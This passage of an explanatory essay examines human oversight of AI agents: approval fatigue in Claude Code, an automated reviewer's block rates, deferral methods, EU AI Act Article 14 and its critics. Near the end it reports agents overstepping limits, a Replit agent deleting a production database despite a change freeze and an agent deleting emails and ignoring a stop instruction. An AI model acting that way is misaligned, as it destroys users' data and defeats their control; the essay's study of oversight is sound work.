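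Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat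 it as a lasting preference.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default on most of its plans. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Human testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using them as a backup would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the reviewer's.

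These are a company's figures for its own product, and the testers had no real project to lose. When Yan's participants had to approve each action, they blocked about 6 points more overreach than a different automated reviewer did. Anthropic's system also still goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

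### When the agent asks for help

An agent that stops to ask a question is making something like a takeover request. The person usually has no time limit, because the agent can wait until they have read the code and understood the problem. The request is useful only if the agent recognises that it needs help.

Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval before an action. Anthropic takes the rise with complexity as evidence that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may stop at the wrong moments. Anthropic's study does not report the share of failed tasks in which the agent had asked for help first, which would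 be a better measure.

Earlier research on whether models know their limits had mixed results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether they would answer a question correctly, but that these estimates became less reliable on new kinds of task. Those models are now old, but this weakness matters when a model has to decide whether to hand an unfamiliar task to a person.

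### Handing over the uncertain cases

Selective prediction turns a model's uncertainty into a rule. The model gives each answer a confidence score, answers when the score is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. The overall error rate is then

*share answered × model's error rate on those + share passed on × person's error rate on those*

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while a person handles the 100 hardest and gets 20 per cent wrong. Together they make 29 errors, 9 by the model and 20 by the person. Raising the confidence threshold for the model to answer would send the person more cases, which would reduce errors only if the person did better on those cases than the model.

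Learning to defer builds that comparison into training. The system learns from past decisions by both the model and the person, and hands over a case when it predicts that the person will make the less serious mistake. A radiology model might keep the scans it reads better than a particular doctor and pass the rest to the doctor. The method depends on the person still performing as they did in the training data. If the doctor loses skill because the model now reads most of the scans, the rule for handing over cases will be out of date.

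Both methods fail when the model is wrong and confident. Training fits the confidence scores to the cases in the training data, but it does not ensure low scores for kinds of cases missing from that data. A classifier that has learned only three diseases may assign a patient with a fourth to one of the three with high confidence. Suppose conditions change in the example above, and the model's error rate rises to 15 per cent on the 900 cases it keeps. It now makes 135 errors, and the person sees none of them. The model still passes on 100 cases, so the number of handovers does not reveal the increase in errors.

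Deferral therefore works best in conditions where developers have tested it. In other conditions, it needs a separate monitor that does not rely on the model's own confidence.

### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

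These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this general kind. He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies do further harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. Responsibility then falls on the human overseer instead of the agency that chose the system, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then letting the public review the decision.

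Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the criticism to agents. They argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone can do it at each decision, and that long use of agents weakens the abilities oversight requires. Their remedies include adding deliberate friction to the software, rotating overseers and having them practice to preserve their skills.

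There is still a good case for oversight rules. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, which partly answers Green's complaint about shifting the burden to the overseer. People do catch some errors, especially visible ones, and a reviewer with authority to reverse a decision can help someone the system has treated wrongly, even if the reviewer would not have caught the error unprompted.

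The weakest part of Article 14 is its reliance on awareness. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still followed planted errors. The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could offer a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without showing that they work. Green's demand for evidence would fix this. Providers could meet it by planting known errors, as the experiments with doctors and programmers did, and reporting how many the overseers found.

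### Pausing, undoing and checking

Pausing an agent helps only if the pause comes before irreversible damage. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude itself classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample.

Some harm happens too quickly for a person to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf (2026)* describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. It warns that users may regain control only after consequential actions have begun or finished. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. Both users had given an instruction that the agent could ignore. A restriction enforced by the surrounding software,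 such as denying the agent permission to delete a database, does not depend on the agent obeying or the user reacting in time.

Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, one person could get through about 44 small functions in an eight-hour day, and an agent can write far more. In early 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Redoing such a task to check it would take a supervisor most of a working day, and newer models take on longer tasks.

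The supervisor does not always need to redo the work, because some results are much easier to check than to produce, as in Sha's sorting example. A computer can also check a formal proof that few people could have written. The supervisor then only needs to judge whether the check covers what matters, a judgment that the programmers who trusted a passing test got wrong. When there is no such check and the supervisor could not have done the work, as with a long analysis in an unfamiliar field, the supervisor can stop the agent at any time but has little basis for deciding when.
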